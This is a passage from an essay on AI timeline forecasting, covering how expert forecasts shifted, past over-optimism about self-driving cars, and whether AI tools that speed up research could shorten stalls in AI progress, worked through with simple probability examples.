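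Opinion has also swung in both directions. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some newer agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his group, the AI Futures Project, the median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

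By contrast, forecasters have usually expected self-driving cars too soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when the cars would arrive, and 27 had already proved too optimistic. Forecasters may be worse at predicting when a product will be reliable enough to sell than when a system will pass a test.

The underestimates of recent progress are a good reason to give less weight to obstacles that forecasters expected to matter by now, but they are much weaker evidence against rare stalls. A forecaster who gave a stall a 5% chance each year would still see an 81% chance of four years without one, so four such years are only weak evidence against that forecast.

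### AI that repairs its own field

The 1980s base rates come from programmes in which people did all the research. AI now does part of it, which could make stalls shorter. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 developers routinely used AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic training data.

AI agents could be particularly useful for investigating unexplained failures. The engineers who trained GPT-4.5 had to rank their hypotheses about a failure, and they ranked the correct one last. A team with enough AI agents could investigate every hypothesis at once.

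Whether agents can carry out a whole repair depends on how easily people can check their work. Suppose a repair takes 20 tasks, and each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success. An agent that had to get all 20 right at the first attempt would complete the repair about once in a million tries. If an engineer could spot each failure and have the agent try that task again, the repair would take 40 attempts on average. Fixes for software bugs are often easy to check, because the crashes stop. A fix for a flaw in the basic design may be much harder to check, since testing a new design can take a long and expensive training run.

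Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI research as mixed. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but had lower success rates on eight-hour ones. Real research also has unclear goals and slow feedback. In a small study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of recent advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled general forecasters.

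How much AI could shorten a stall depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a repair would take five years without AI, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. That part then takes 0.4 years and the rest takes one year, for a total of 1.4 years, which is too short to count as a stall. If AI makes only half of the work ten times faster, the repair takes 2.75 years.

Sarma and colleagues describe a more pessimistic view, in which current systems can't reach AGI or invent the designs that would, so people would have to make the breakthrough themselves. AI's recent successes in mathematics are some evidence against this view, because they required new ideas. But a computer can check a proof quickly, so these successes are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent a new kind of AI.

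Even if progress stopped, existing AI systems would keep working. Researchers who got stuck in 2028 could use the AI of 2028 to help them, which the logicians of 1986 could not do. This is a strong reason to expect stalls to be shorter than they used to be.

Faster research would also reach hidden obstacles sooner. If AI doubled the pace, the next ten years would contain 20 years' worth of research, and the chance of a stall in the base-rate example would rise from 14% to 24%. If AI also resolved half of these stalls before they had lasted several years, the chance of a lasting one would fall back to about 14%. Nobody knows whether AI would resolve half of them, nearly all of them, or only those that people could have resolved quickly anyway.
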